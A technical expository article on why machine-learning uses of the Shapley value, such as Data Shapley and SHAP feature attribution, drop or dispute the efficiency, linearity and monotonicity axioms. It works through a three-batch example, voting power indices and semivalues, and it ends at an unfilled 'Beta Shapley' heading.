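# Why efficiency, linearity and monotonicity are dropped as axioms when Shapley values are applied to machine learning

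## The Shapley value and the axioms behind it

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the result of joint work among the participants. Each participant receives the average amount by which the result changes when that participant joins the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player.

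Machine-learning researchers use the Shapley value for data valuation and feature attribution. Data valuation scores the examples in a training set by their effect on the trained model's performance. Feature attribution scores the inputs to a model, such as a loan applicant's income and age, by their effect on a prediction. Researchers usually justify both uses on the grounds that a short list of conditions, or axioms, seems like a reasonable standard of fairness, and the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all of them. The justification is therefore only as strong as the axioms. Researchers gave up efficiency first, then linearity, and they still dispute monotonicity, partly because the word names two different conditions.

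### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A player is whatever receives a score, such as a training example, an input feature, or a passage of text in a language model's context. A coalition is any set of players, including the empty set ∅ and the full set N. A utility function U assigns a number to every coalition, and the players together with U make up a game. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so a game with three players consists of eight numbers. The following game is the example throughout.

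| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The players could be three batches of training data, and U the percentage points of accuracy a model gains over guessing when trained on the coalition's batches. Batch 1 is the most useful alone, but it overlaps with the others. Batches 1 and 2 together gain 7 points, although their separate gains add up to 9. Batches 2 and 3 are weak alone but complement each other, gaining 8 points together although their separate gains add up to 5.

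The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is the change in U when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). Each player in the example has four marginal contributions.

| Player | Joining ∅ | Joining one other player | Joining one other player | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 | {2}: 7 − 3 = 4 | {3}: 6 − 2 = 4 | {2,3}: 9 − 8 = 1 |
| 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | {1}: 7 − 6 = 1 | {3}: 8 − 2 = 6 | {1,3}: 9 − 6 = 3 |
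| 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 | {1}: 6 − 6 = 0 | {2}: 8 − 3 = 5 | {1,2}: 9 − 7 = 2 |

Player 1 adds the most to an empty coalition and the least to a coalition of the other two, so any ranking of the players depends on how much weight each marginal contribution gets.

### Two forms of the formula

The Shapley value of player i, written φᵢ(U), is a weighted average of all its marginal contributions:

φᵢ(U) = Σ w(|S|) × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)], where w(s) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

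The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The weights have a simple reading. One first averages the marginal contributions to coalitions of the same size, and then averages those results over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1. For three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The example gives:

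- φ₁ = 6/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 1/3 = 22/6, or about 3.67
- φ₂ = 3/3 + 1/6 + 6/6 + 3/3 = 19/6, or about 3.17
- φ₃ = 2/3 + 0/6 + 5/6 + 2/3 = 13/6, or about 2.17

The second form uses random orders. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and each player receives its marginal contribution to those already present. The Shapley value is the average of what the player receives:

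φᵢ(U) = (1/n!) × Σ [U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the players, and P is the set of players ahead of i in each order. The two forms agree because the players ahead of i are exactly the coalition S in s! (n − s − 1)! of these orders, since the players in S can be arranged in s! ways and those behind i in (n − s − 1)! ways.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds | Total |
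|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 9 |

The random-order form can also be used to approximate the Shapley value. An exact calculation needs U for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra player. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe the simplest approximation, which is to draw some orders at random and average the marginal contributions over only those orders.

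### The four axioms

The choice of these weights needs a justification, since other weights are possible, as are rules that ignore marginal contributions. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, approach the question through a cruder rule, which scores each player by the average utility of the coalitions that contain it. In the example above, that rule gives scores of 7, 6.75 and 6.25, which total 20, although the three players together produce only 9.

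The efficiency axiom excludes such a result. Under efficiency, the scores add up to what the full set achieves beyond the empty set:

Σ φᵢ(U) = U(N) − U(∅)

The Shapley value satisfies efficiency because the players' contributions in each order of arrival add up to the difference in value between the full coalition and the empty one, and averaging over the orders preserves this total. Every row of the table of orders shows the same sum. Efficiency suits a setting in which the players have something to divide. Shapley's paper assumes such a setting, with utility that players can transfer to one another.

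Symmetry, also known as equal treatment, requires that φᵢ(U) = φⱼ(U) whenever U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. Two copies of the same training example must therefore receive the same score. Some authors use "symmetry" for a stronger condition, which Gevaert and Saeys call anonymity: relabeling the players moves the scores with the labels and does not otherwise change them.

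The null player axiom requires that a player who never changes a coalition's value get a score of zero. If U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S) for every S, then φᵢ(U) = 0. The dummy axiom extends this by requiring that a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition get a score of c. Many papers use "dummy" for both. Gevaert and Saeys motivate the dummy axiom with a second defect of the crude rule. In their three-player game, one player adds exactly 1 to every coalition, yet the crude rule gives it 4.25. If a second player becomes more productive, so that every coalition containing it is worth 3 more, the first player's score rises to 5.75, although it contributes no more than before.

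Linearity relates the scores in different games. Take two utility functions U and V on the same players, and any two numbers a and b. Then

φᵢ(aU + bV) = a φᵢ(U) + b φᵢ(V)

Additivity is the case a = b = 1. Suppose U measures accuracy on one test set, V measures it on another, and an analyst cares about the plain average of the two. Linearity lets the analyst score the training data on each test set separately and average the scores. Unlike efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, linearity places no condition on the scores within a single game. But as Gevaert and Saeys recount, any rule that satisfies both linearity and the null player axiom is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that do not depend on U.

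### Why only one rule satisfies them

Shapley proved in 1953 that his three axioms determine the value uniquely; modern accounts list four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives the original versions: symmetry under relabelling, additivity, and an efficiency axiom that also implies the null player axiom. Under this efficiency axiom, if players outside a coalition T never affect U, so that U(S) = U(S ∩ T) for every S, the scores within T must add up to U(T). Setting T = N gives ordinary efficiency. If player i has no effect, the axiom applies both to N and to N without i. The two sets of scores then have the same total, so i's score is zero.

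The modern proof starts with unanimity games, where three axioms are enough to determine every player's score. For each non-empty coalition R, the unanimity game u_R gives a coalition the value 1 if it contains all of R, and 0 otherwise. Players outside R have no effect, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each member of R receives 1/|R|.

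Linearity extends the result to all other games. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition, and they are linearly independent. Every game with U(∅) = 0 is therefore a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. If U(∅) is not zero, subtracting it from every value of U makes it zero without changing any marginal contribution. Since the axioms fix the scores in each unanimity game, linearity fixes them in the weighted sum. Checking that the Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms completes the proof.

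In the running example, the weight on each single player's unanimity game is the utility that player achieves alone: 6, 3 and 2. The weight on {1,2} is what the pair achieves beyond its members' separate results, 7 − 6 − 3 = −2. Similarly, {1,3} has weight −2 and {2,3} has weight 3. The full set has weight −1, which brings the total to 9. Splitting each coalition's weight equally among its members gives player 1 a value of 6 − 2/2 − 2/2 − 1/3 ≈ 3.67, as before.

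Shapley's theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two coalitions without common members never do worse together than the sum of their separate results. The example falls outside that class, because players 1 and 2 reach 7 together but a total of 9 separately. So do many games in machine learning, since training examples often duplicate one another's information. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a new proof that covers all games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, later showed that to fix the scores for one game U, it is enough to impose the axioms on the games built from U's subgames by addition and subtraction. A subgame of U counts only the players in some chosen coalition.

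### Two conditions called monotonicity

Some lists of axioms include monotonicity, but two conditions share that name. Single-game monotonicity requires that a player that never lowers U receive a score of at least zero. All twelve marginal contributions in the example are zero or more, so all three scores must be too. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) includes this condition among its axioms for semivalues, the family of rules that keep Shapley's other axioms but need not satisfy efficiency. The condition is also called positivity, for instance in *Some properties for probabilistic and multinomial (probabilistic) values*.

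Gevaert and Saeys state single-game monotonicity slightly more narrowly, only for games in which no player ever lowers U. The two versions are equivalent for rules that satisfy linearity and the null player axiom. Such a rule gives each player a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. For any coalition T without player i, there is a game in which a coalition has the value 1 if it contains T and at least one further player, and 0 otherwise. No player ever lowers U in this game, and i's only non-zero marginal contribution is 1, when it joins T. Player i's score is therefore the weight on T, which must be zero or more under the narrow condition. Since no weight is negative, a player that never lowers U cannot receive a negative score in any game, even if other players lower U.

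Strong monotonicity requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game U as in game V, then φᵢ(U) ≥ φᵢ(V). Suppose that U({1,2}) in the example rises from 7 to 8 and nothing else changes. Players 1 and 2 each add one more when they join the other, so neither score may fall, and their Shapley values rise to 3.83 and 3.33. Player 3 now adds less to the pair, and its value drops to 1.83. Young (1982) proposed the condition in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* and proved that the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies it together with efficiency and symmetry. His journal article, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), recommends the value for applications in which the game itself changes, such as cost sharing.

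For a linear rule, single-game monotonicity and strong monotonicity are equivalent. If player i contributes at least as much in U as in V, then adding it to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value in the difference game U − V. Single-game monotonicity gives it a score of at least zero in that game, and by linearity that score equals φᵢ(U) − φᵢ(V). A nonlinear rule can satisfy single-game monotonicity but violate strong monotonicity. One such rule divides all Shapley values by the largest one, so that the top player always scores 1. A player that never lowers U still scores at least zero. But player 2 in the example starts at 3.17/3.67 ≈ 0.86, and if player 1 improves so that every coalition containing it gains 3, player 2 falls to 3.17/6.67 ≈ 0.48. Player 2's marginal contributions have not changed, so the rescaled scores violate strong monotonicity.

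The term "consistency" is also ambiguous. In the literature on SHAP, a widely used family of feature-attribution methods based on the Shapley value, it means strong monotonicity. Li et al. use it for a different condition, which concerns adding a player to the game.

### Where the utility function comes from

The axioms take U as given, but in machine learning someone has to construct it. For data valuation, U depends on a training set, a learning algorithm and a measure of performance, such as accuracy on held-out test examples. U(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. U(∅) is the performance without any training data, such as the accuracy of guessing, so it is often above zero. Each value of U requires a training run, and a set of only 100 examples has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions, so an exact calculation is infeasible for a general model.

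In feature attribution, the model f already exists, and the players are the features of one particular input x. U(S) should represent the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the absent values need substitutes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three standard ways to choose them. The single-reference version takes the absent values from one fixed input, such as a blank image. The marginal version averages the output over absent values from many reference inputs, regardless of the features in S. The conditional version averages only over inputs that match x on the features in S. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice among these versions as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution, and note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are statistically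 independent.

Merrick and Taly show how much depends on it with two toy models for a removals company. One model recommends hiring every male applicant, and the other recommends only men who lift well. The applicants are 50% men who lift well, 40% men who do not, and 10% women, none of whom lift well. Both models output 1 for a man who lifts well. Merrick and Taly calculated exact Shapley values for this applicant under the utility functions of four published methods.

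| Method and its source of absent values | Men-only model: sex | Men-only model: lifting | Men-who-lift model: sex | Men-who-lift model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: applicants who match on the known features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP: all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| QII: all applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME: all possible values, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

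The first row satisfies the null player axiom, even though lifting receives half the credit from a model that ignores it. The average output over all applicants is 0.9. Every applicant who lifts well is a man, so the expected output rises to 1 when an applicant is known to lift well. Lifting therefore has a marginal contribution of 0.1 to the empty coalition and is not a null player in this game. The second model's scores in the first three rows are unequal for a similar reason. The model treats its two features alike, but being male is more common among applicants than lifting well, so the features are not symmetric players. The uniqueness theorem determines one set of scores for each utility function, but not which utility function to use.

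That choice also determines what the scores measure. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, examined a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man, age and sex received much of the credit when the reference inputs came from the general population, since many people in that population are younger or female. When the reference group was older men, the effect of sex vanished and that of age shrank, while physical activity became much more important, because being active distinguishes a man more clearly from others his age.

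## Values without efficiency in game theory, 1954 to 1988

Game theorists dropped efficiency decades before anyone applied the Shapley value to machine learning, because they had started to use values for purposes other than dividing a payoff. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, distinguishes distributing wealth fairly among the players, which calls for efficiency, from helping each player assess their own prospects in the game. These assessments may rest on private information and need not add up to the total payoff. Much of the early work on such assessments concerned voting.

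### Voting power

A voting rule is a game in which U(S) is 1 if the voters in S can pass a motion by themselves, and 0 otherwise. In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, Weber (1979) gives two examples in which a voter's share of the votes is a poor measure of their power. Suppose three districts contain 45%, 45% and 10% of the population, each district's legislator has the same share of the votes, and a motion needs 51% of the votes to pass. Any two legislators can pass a motion and none can do so alone, so the small district has as much power as each of the large ones. If four districts contain 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, the fourth legislator's votes never affect the result.

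Luxembourg was in the same position as the fourth legislator from 1958 to 1972, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) describe in *Voting in the European Union*. In the Council of the European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A motion needed twelve votes to pass. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never bring a total up to twelve.

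*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed the Shapley value as a measure of power. Suppose voters join a coalition one at a time in random order. The pivotal voter is the one who turns the coalition from losing to winning, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability of being pivotal. Every order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the indices add up to 1.

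The other well-known index counts coalitions instead of orders. Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician, devised it in 1946 while studying hypothetical votes in the UN General Assembly. His work went largely unnoticed until John Banzhaf, an American attorney, published a similar analysis in 1965. Suppose each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. Voter i is decisive if the motion passes with i's support and fails without it, and the Penrose–Banzhaf index is the probability of this. The same formula gives the Banzhaf value of any game:

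βᵢ(U) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, so the Banzhaf value is the plain average of i's marginal contributions. Penrose also showed that a voter with index β is on the winning side with probability 1/2 + β/2, so even a powerless voter (β = 0) is on the winning side half the time by luck.

### Why the probabilities need not add up to one

Weber's example of the 45%, 45% and 10% districts is the three-voter majority game. Each voter adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to a coalition of one other voter, and 0 to the coalition of both others. The Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 for each voter. The Banzhaf value is 2/4 = 1/2 for each, for a total of 3/2.

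The total exceeds 1 because two voters can be decisive in the same vote. The three voters can vote in eight ways. In six of these, the result is two against one, and either member of the majority could reverse it. In the other two, the vote is unanimous and nobody could change the result alone. The average number of decisive voters is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 3/2, which equals the sum of the three probabilities. Under a rule that requires all three to agree, each voter is decisive with probability 1/4 and the total is 3/4. With 101 voters and simple majority rule, each is decisive with probability about 0.08 and the total is about 8.

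Many analysts nevertheless divide each index by the total to get shares of power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński do so to compare bodies with different numbers of members. In the 1958 Council, the three large states were each decisive with probability 5/16, and Belgium and the Netherlands each with probability 3/16. The total is 21/16, so the normalised indices are 5/21 and 3/21. Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* that only the original index has a clear meaning as a probability.

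Weber's 1979 paper contains a stronger objection. The divisor adds up probabilities that belong to different people, which Weber compares to adding apples and oranges. This can produce very strange results. Suppose three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, a great many small voters share another 10, and a motion needs 55. The small voters usually split about evenly, so a motion gets about 5 of their votes. With this support, the second and third large voters together have almost exactly 55, so each small voter has a slight chance of tipping the result. With k small voters, that chance is proportional to 1/√k, so the sum over all of them grows in proportion to √k, and the normalised indices of the three large voters fall to zero as k increases. If the largest voter gives a few votes to the small ones, the second and third voters have slightly more support than they need, and the normalised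 indices of all three large voters approach 1/3, so the largest voter appears to gain power by giving up votes.

Weber took this as an argument for the Shapley–Shubik index and against every other semivalue. The example counts more against normalisation than against the Banzhaf value itself. By another result in the same paper, the largest voter's unnormalised index approaches 5/8 in the problematic case, compared with 1/2 after the voter gives a few votes away and the 3/4 it would approach after the voter gained a few. The normalised index is also not linear, because it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and by Shapley's theorem the Shapley value is the only linear rule that does so.

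Under the original Banzhaf value, if two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Gevaert and Saeys call this property 2-efficiency. In the majority game, two voters who always vote together always win, so their joint value is 1, the sum of 1/2 and 1/2. Their joint Shapley value is also 1, but their separate Shapley values add up to only 2/3. The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies 2-efficiency.

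### What each axiom does to the weights

Weber's 1988 chapter shows how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules. *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (Martino, 2020) does the same for games in which some coalitions cannot form.

**Linearity.** Any game is a weighted sum of elementary games, each of which gives one coalition utility 1 and all others 0. Under linearity, player i's score in a game with utility U is therefore Σ a(T) U(T), where the sum runs over all coalitions T and a(T) is player i's score in the elementary game where T has utility 1. The coefficients a(T) do not depend on U, and linearity alone allows them to be any numbers.

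**The dummy axiom.** Take a coalition T without i, and a game in which T and T ∪ {i} have utility 1 and all other coalitions have 0. Player i never changes the utility in this game, so its score, a(T) + a(T ∪ {i}), must be zero. The two coefficients are therefore equal and opposite, and the score becomes a weighted sum of marginal contributions:

φᵢ(U) = Σ p(T) × [U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T)]

*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) includes a version of this step that the proof assistant Lean has checked. The next step uses a game in which player i adds 1 to every coalition it joins. Player i's score is then the sum of the weights, which the dummy axiom requires to be 1. Martino (2020), in *Cooperative Games on Simplicial Complexes*, shows that if a player that always adds c must instead receive λc, for some λ between 0 and 1, the weights add up to λ.

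**Single-game monotonicity** excludes negative weights, which the dummy axiom still allows. For example, one rule doubles a player's marginal contribution to all the others and subtracts what the player achieves alone. Its weights add up to 2 − 1 = 1, as the dummy axiom requires, but in the example of the three training batches, player 1 gets 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, although it never lowers accuracy. Without negative weights, the weights form a probability distribution over the coalitions that player i might join. Weber calls such a rule a probabilistic value. Each player can interpret the weight on T as their own estimate of the chance that they will join coalition T, and the score as their expected contribution.

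Without symmetry, different players can have different weights. Weber's version of symmetry is anonymity, which requires that relabelling the players relabels their scores in the same way. A relabelling that keeps i fixed can turn any coalition T without i into any other such coalition of the same size, so i's weights can depend only on coalition size. Swapping the labels of i and j shows that both players must have the same weights. The weight p(T) therefore becomes w(|T|), and the rules that remain are the semivalues. If a rule already satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom, the weaker condition that interchangeable players get equal scores gives the same result.

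**Efficiency.** Add up all the players' scores and collect the terms that contain U(T), where T has t members. Each member contributes U(T) with weight w(t − 1), by joining the other members. Each of the n − t outsiders subtracts it with weight w(t), by joining T. Efficiency requires these terms to cancel for every coalition except the empty set and the full set, and the full set to have a total weight of 1:

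t × w(t − 1) = (n − t) × w(t), and n × w(n − 1) = 1

For three players, the second equation gives w(2) = 1/3, and the first then gives w(1) = 1/6 and w(0) = 1/3. These are the Shapley weights, and the same steps give the Shapley weights for any n. With the Banzhaf weights, the terms for smaller coalitions do not cancel, so the total depends on more than U(N). If U(∅) = 0, the three scores add up to 3/4 of U(N), plus 1/4 of the utility of each pair, minus 1/4 of the utility of each single player. In the majority game, the total is 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2.

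More than one rule is possible if efficiency is required but symmetry is not. Weber proved that a probabilistic value is efficient exactly when it averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, with any fixed probabilities for the orders. For example, if the batches always arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, they get 6, 1 and 2, which add up to 9.

### Semivalues for games of every size

The argument so far concerns a fixed number of players. For n players, any non-negative weights by size define a semivalue, provided that the weights on all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions without i add up to 1. Dubey, Neyman and Weber looked for rules that cover finite games of every size and give the same scores after a null player joins the game. Each coalition S in the smaller game then corresponds to two in the larger one, with and without the new player. If wₙ(s) is the weight on a coalition of size s in a game with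 n players, it follows that

wₙ(s) = wₙ₊₁(s) + wₙ₊₁(s + 1)

Some weights that work for three players violate this condition. For instance, a rule could count only a player's marginal contributions to coalitions of one other player, with weight 1/2 on each. Since w₃(0) and w₃(2) are zero, all four weights for four-player games would have to be zero, but w₄(1) + w₄(2) must equal w₃(1) = 1/2.

The theorem of Dubey, Neyman and Weber, published in 1981, identifies all the rules that do work. Every semivalue on the finite games has weights of the form

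wₙ(s) = ∫₀¹ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dμ(t)

where μ is a probability measure on the interval from 0 to 1. Every such measure gives a semivalue, and different measures give different ones. To interpret the formula, suppose a number t is drawn from μ, and each of the other players then takes part with probability t, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly the players in S take part is tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, averaged over t. The semivalue is i's expected marginal contribution to the players who take part.

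One of the paper's two proofs derives this description from de Finetti's theorem in probability. The weights define the chance that each group of the other players is present, and the condition on null players makes these chances agree across games of different sizes. These chances together describe an infinite sequence of random yes-or-no events, one for each possible player, and symmetry makes the order of the players irrelevant. By de Finetti's theorem, every such sequence is equivalent to drawing a probability t at random and then tossing a coin with that bias for each player. The measure μ is the distribution of t.

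Terminology varies in current machine-learning papers. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for the requirement that a new player who always adds c receives a score of c and leaves the other players' scores unchanged. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reserves "semi-value" for rules that meet this requirement and uses "probabilistic value" for any rule with non-negative weights that depend on coalition size.

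The table shows four measures, with the weights and scores they give in the example of the three training batches.

| Value | Measure μ | w(0), w(1), w(2) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Uniform on [0, 1] | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 3.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | All mass at t = 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 9.25 |
| Leave-one-out | All mass at t = 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
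| Player alone | All mass at t = 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

Other single points give the weighted Banzhaf values. A family of smooth densities gives the Beta Shapley values, which researchers later introduced to score training data.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values put the batches in the same order, as they always do with three players, because in any three-player game the two values differ by the same amount for every player. Here each Banzhaf score is 1/12 higher. With four or more players, the two orders can differ. Leave-one-out gives a different order even with three players. Batches 2 and 3 together gain 8 of the 9 percentage points, so removing batch 1 lowers accuracy by only 1 point, and batch 1 comes last even though it is the most useful batch on its own. The three leave-one-out scores add up to 6, which leaves 3 points of accuracy unassigned.

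The measure also affects how far the total can exceed an efficient one. If U(∅) = 0, no player ever lowers U, and μ has a density that never exceeds M, then another theorem in Dubey, Neyman and Weber's paper implies that the scores add up to at most M × U(N). The uniform measure has density 1, so the limit for the Shapley value is U(N). The Banzhaf and leave-one-out measures each put all their mass at one point and have no density, and for them no fixed multiple of U(N) limits the total in every game. For example, when all n players are indispensable, leave-one-out gives each of them U(N), so the total is n × U(N).

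Weber used the same measures to argue for the Shapley value. Suppose the other players take random positions on a line from 0 to 1, while player i draws a position from μ and joins everyone ahead of it. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to stand exactly in the middle while the others are placed at random, and these expectations are incompatible. Only the uniform measure gives every player the same expectations about their own position as about everyone else's. This is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value when the scores must describe a single process of coalition formation. It is a weaker reason when each score is used for a separate question, such as how much accuracy would fall if one batch were removed.

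## Dropping efficiency when valuing training data, 2019 to 2026

Two papers from 2019 brought the Shapley value into data valuation, and both started from the problem of how to pay for data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the market has to divide the payments among the patients. The first desirable property they list is efficiency, which they call "group rationality". They reason that a rational group would expect to distribute everything it earns.

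Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, gave the method its usual name, Data Shapley. They too ask how to compensate people, such as 1,000 patients whose records train a model of heart disease, but they leave out efficiency and require only the null player axiom, symmetry and additivity. They state that any rule with these three properties is the Shapley value up to a constant factor. This is false as stated, since every semivalue has all three. Their proof relies on Shapley's theorem, which also requires efficiency. The omission matters because they reject leave-one-out for failing their conditions, but it meets all three and violates only Shapley's efficiency axiom.

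They also say they do not propose to pay people exactly their Data Shapley values, and that the scores are more useful for the insight they provide. Most of their experiments use the scores this way. In one, they trained a skin lesion classifier on 1,155 images from a web search and tested it on images taken by specialists. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 37.8% after they deleted the images with negative scores and gave more weight to those with high scores. Such uses have made Data Shapley a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), a paper on how the method can mislead people who use it to select data.

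### Money, rankings and verification

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, were the first to base a data valuation method on dropping efficiency. They call the axiom "not essential" in machine learning and write that it "might not be sensible nor verifiable in practice". Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, add that the utility function often has no direct connection to money, so the scores don't need to sum to a particular total. In the running example, the three training batches raise accuracy by 9 percentage points, a gain that can't be paid out like money. Many applications also need only a ranking. For instance, an analyst cleaning a dataset inspects or deletes the points with the lowest scores, regardless of what the scores add up to.

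The remark about verification is less clear. Checking the sum requires only U(N) and U(∅). Checking whether scores with the right sum are the Shapley values takes exponentially many training runs, which is infeasible on a dataset of realistic size. Each run also gives only an estimate of U. Ghorbani and Zou point out that a finite test set measures a model's accuracy with some error, and many training algorithms are random.

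The usual estimator produces the correct sum automatically, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual scores are correct. The contributions in any one order add up to U(N) − U(∅), because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once (see the table of orders above). A single random order therefore gives the correct total, even though in the order 1, 2, 3 batch 2 receives 1 instead of its Shapley value of 3.17. Averaging over more orders improves the scores without changing the total. Noise in the intermediate utilities also cancels, so only errors in U(N) and U(∅) affect the total.

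Ghorbani and Zou's faster version stops partway through an order once the model's performance is within a chosen tolerance of U(N), and gives the remaining points zero for that order. The total is then wrong by less than the tolerance, however wrong the individual scores are. Jia and colleagues' estimator uses efficiency more directly. It estimates the differences between pairs of scores from the utilities of random coalitions, then solves for scores that fit these differences and have the correct sum. The sum is needed because the differences alone determine the scores only up to a constant added to all of them. For n points, the method needs on the order of n(log n)² utility evaluations, compared with n² log n for random orders. But because the method forces the sum to be correct, the sum can't be used to check the scores.

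The accuracy of the individual scores is much more expensive to guarantee. Jia and colleagues give a bound for random orders: to keep the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true scores below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

m = (2r²n/ε²) × log(2n/δ)

orders, where r is the range of U. For 1,000 points, a utility between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 212 million orders with 1,000 utility evaluations each. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may suffice in practice, but the contrast with the single order that secures the sum is very large.

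Another kind of check compares an estimator with a formula for large games. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derive one for markets with many data owners. They assume that the owners are independent draws from one population and that utility depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data. With I owners, the Shapley value of owner i is then approximately

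(nᵢcᵢ / n̄) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

Here nᵢ is the number of examples the owner holds, n̄ is the average number, and cᵢ measures how the owner's data differ from the population in ways that affect utility. The error is of order 1/I. With 1,000 owners, the sum in brackets is about 7.5, so the error may not be small compared with the formula's value.

Other axioms share these difficulties. Confirming that a point is a null player requires knowing its marginal contribution to every coalition, which is much harder than checking a sum. The verification argument is therefore a weak reason to drop efficiency in particular, though it is a good reason not to trust the values just because they add up to the correct total.

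### What rescaling changes

Kwon and Zou observe that doubling every Shapley value violates efficiency but preserves the ranking, so the doubled values are equally useful for identifying bad data. Li and colleagues likewise report that researchers often regard efficiency as a redundant normalisation when only the ranking matters.

The observation establishes that a ranking does not depend on the total. It does not follow that efficiency has no effect on the ranking, because the axiom also fixes the weights on coalitions of different sizes. Suppose each of the other batches takes part with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected marginal contributions in the running example are:

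- Batch 1: 6 − 4t − t²
- Batch 2: 3 + t − t²
- Batch 3: 2 + t − t²

Batch 1 ranks first if t is below 0.6, second if t is between 0.6 and 0.8, and last if t is above 0.8. These scores are the weighted Banzhaf values, and leave-one-out is the limiting case t = 1. Every semivalue on games of all sizes averages such scores over some distribution of t, and in this game only the mean of t affects the order. Efficiency requires the uniform distribution, whose mean is 1/2, so batch 1 ranks first. Without efficiency, an analyst can get any of the three orders by choosing a different distribution.

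Rescaling can also restore efficiency to a rule that lacks it. The Banzhaf values of the three batches add up to 9.25, and multiplying them by 9/9.25 gives 3.65, 3.16 and 2.19, which add up to 9. But rescaling makes the rule nonlinear, as with the normalised voting index, because the multiplier depends on the game. If a second test shows a gain of 1 point only when the model trains on all three batches, the rescaled scores for that test are 1/3 each, and batch 1's scores on the two tests add up to 3.98. In the combined game, the Banzhaf values are 4, 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to U(N) = 10 without rescaling, so batch 1 gets 4 rather than 3.98.

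### Beta Shapley

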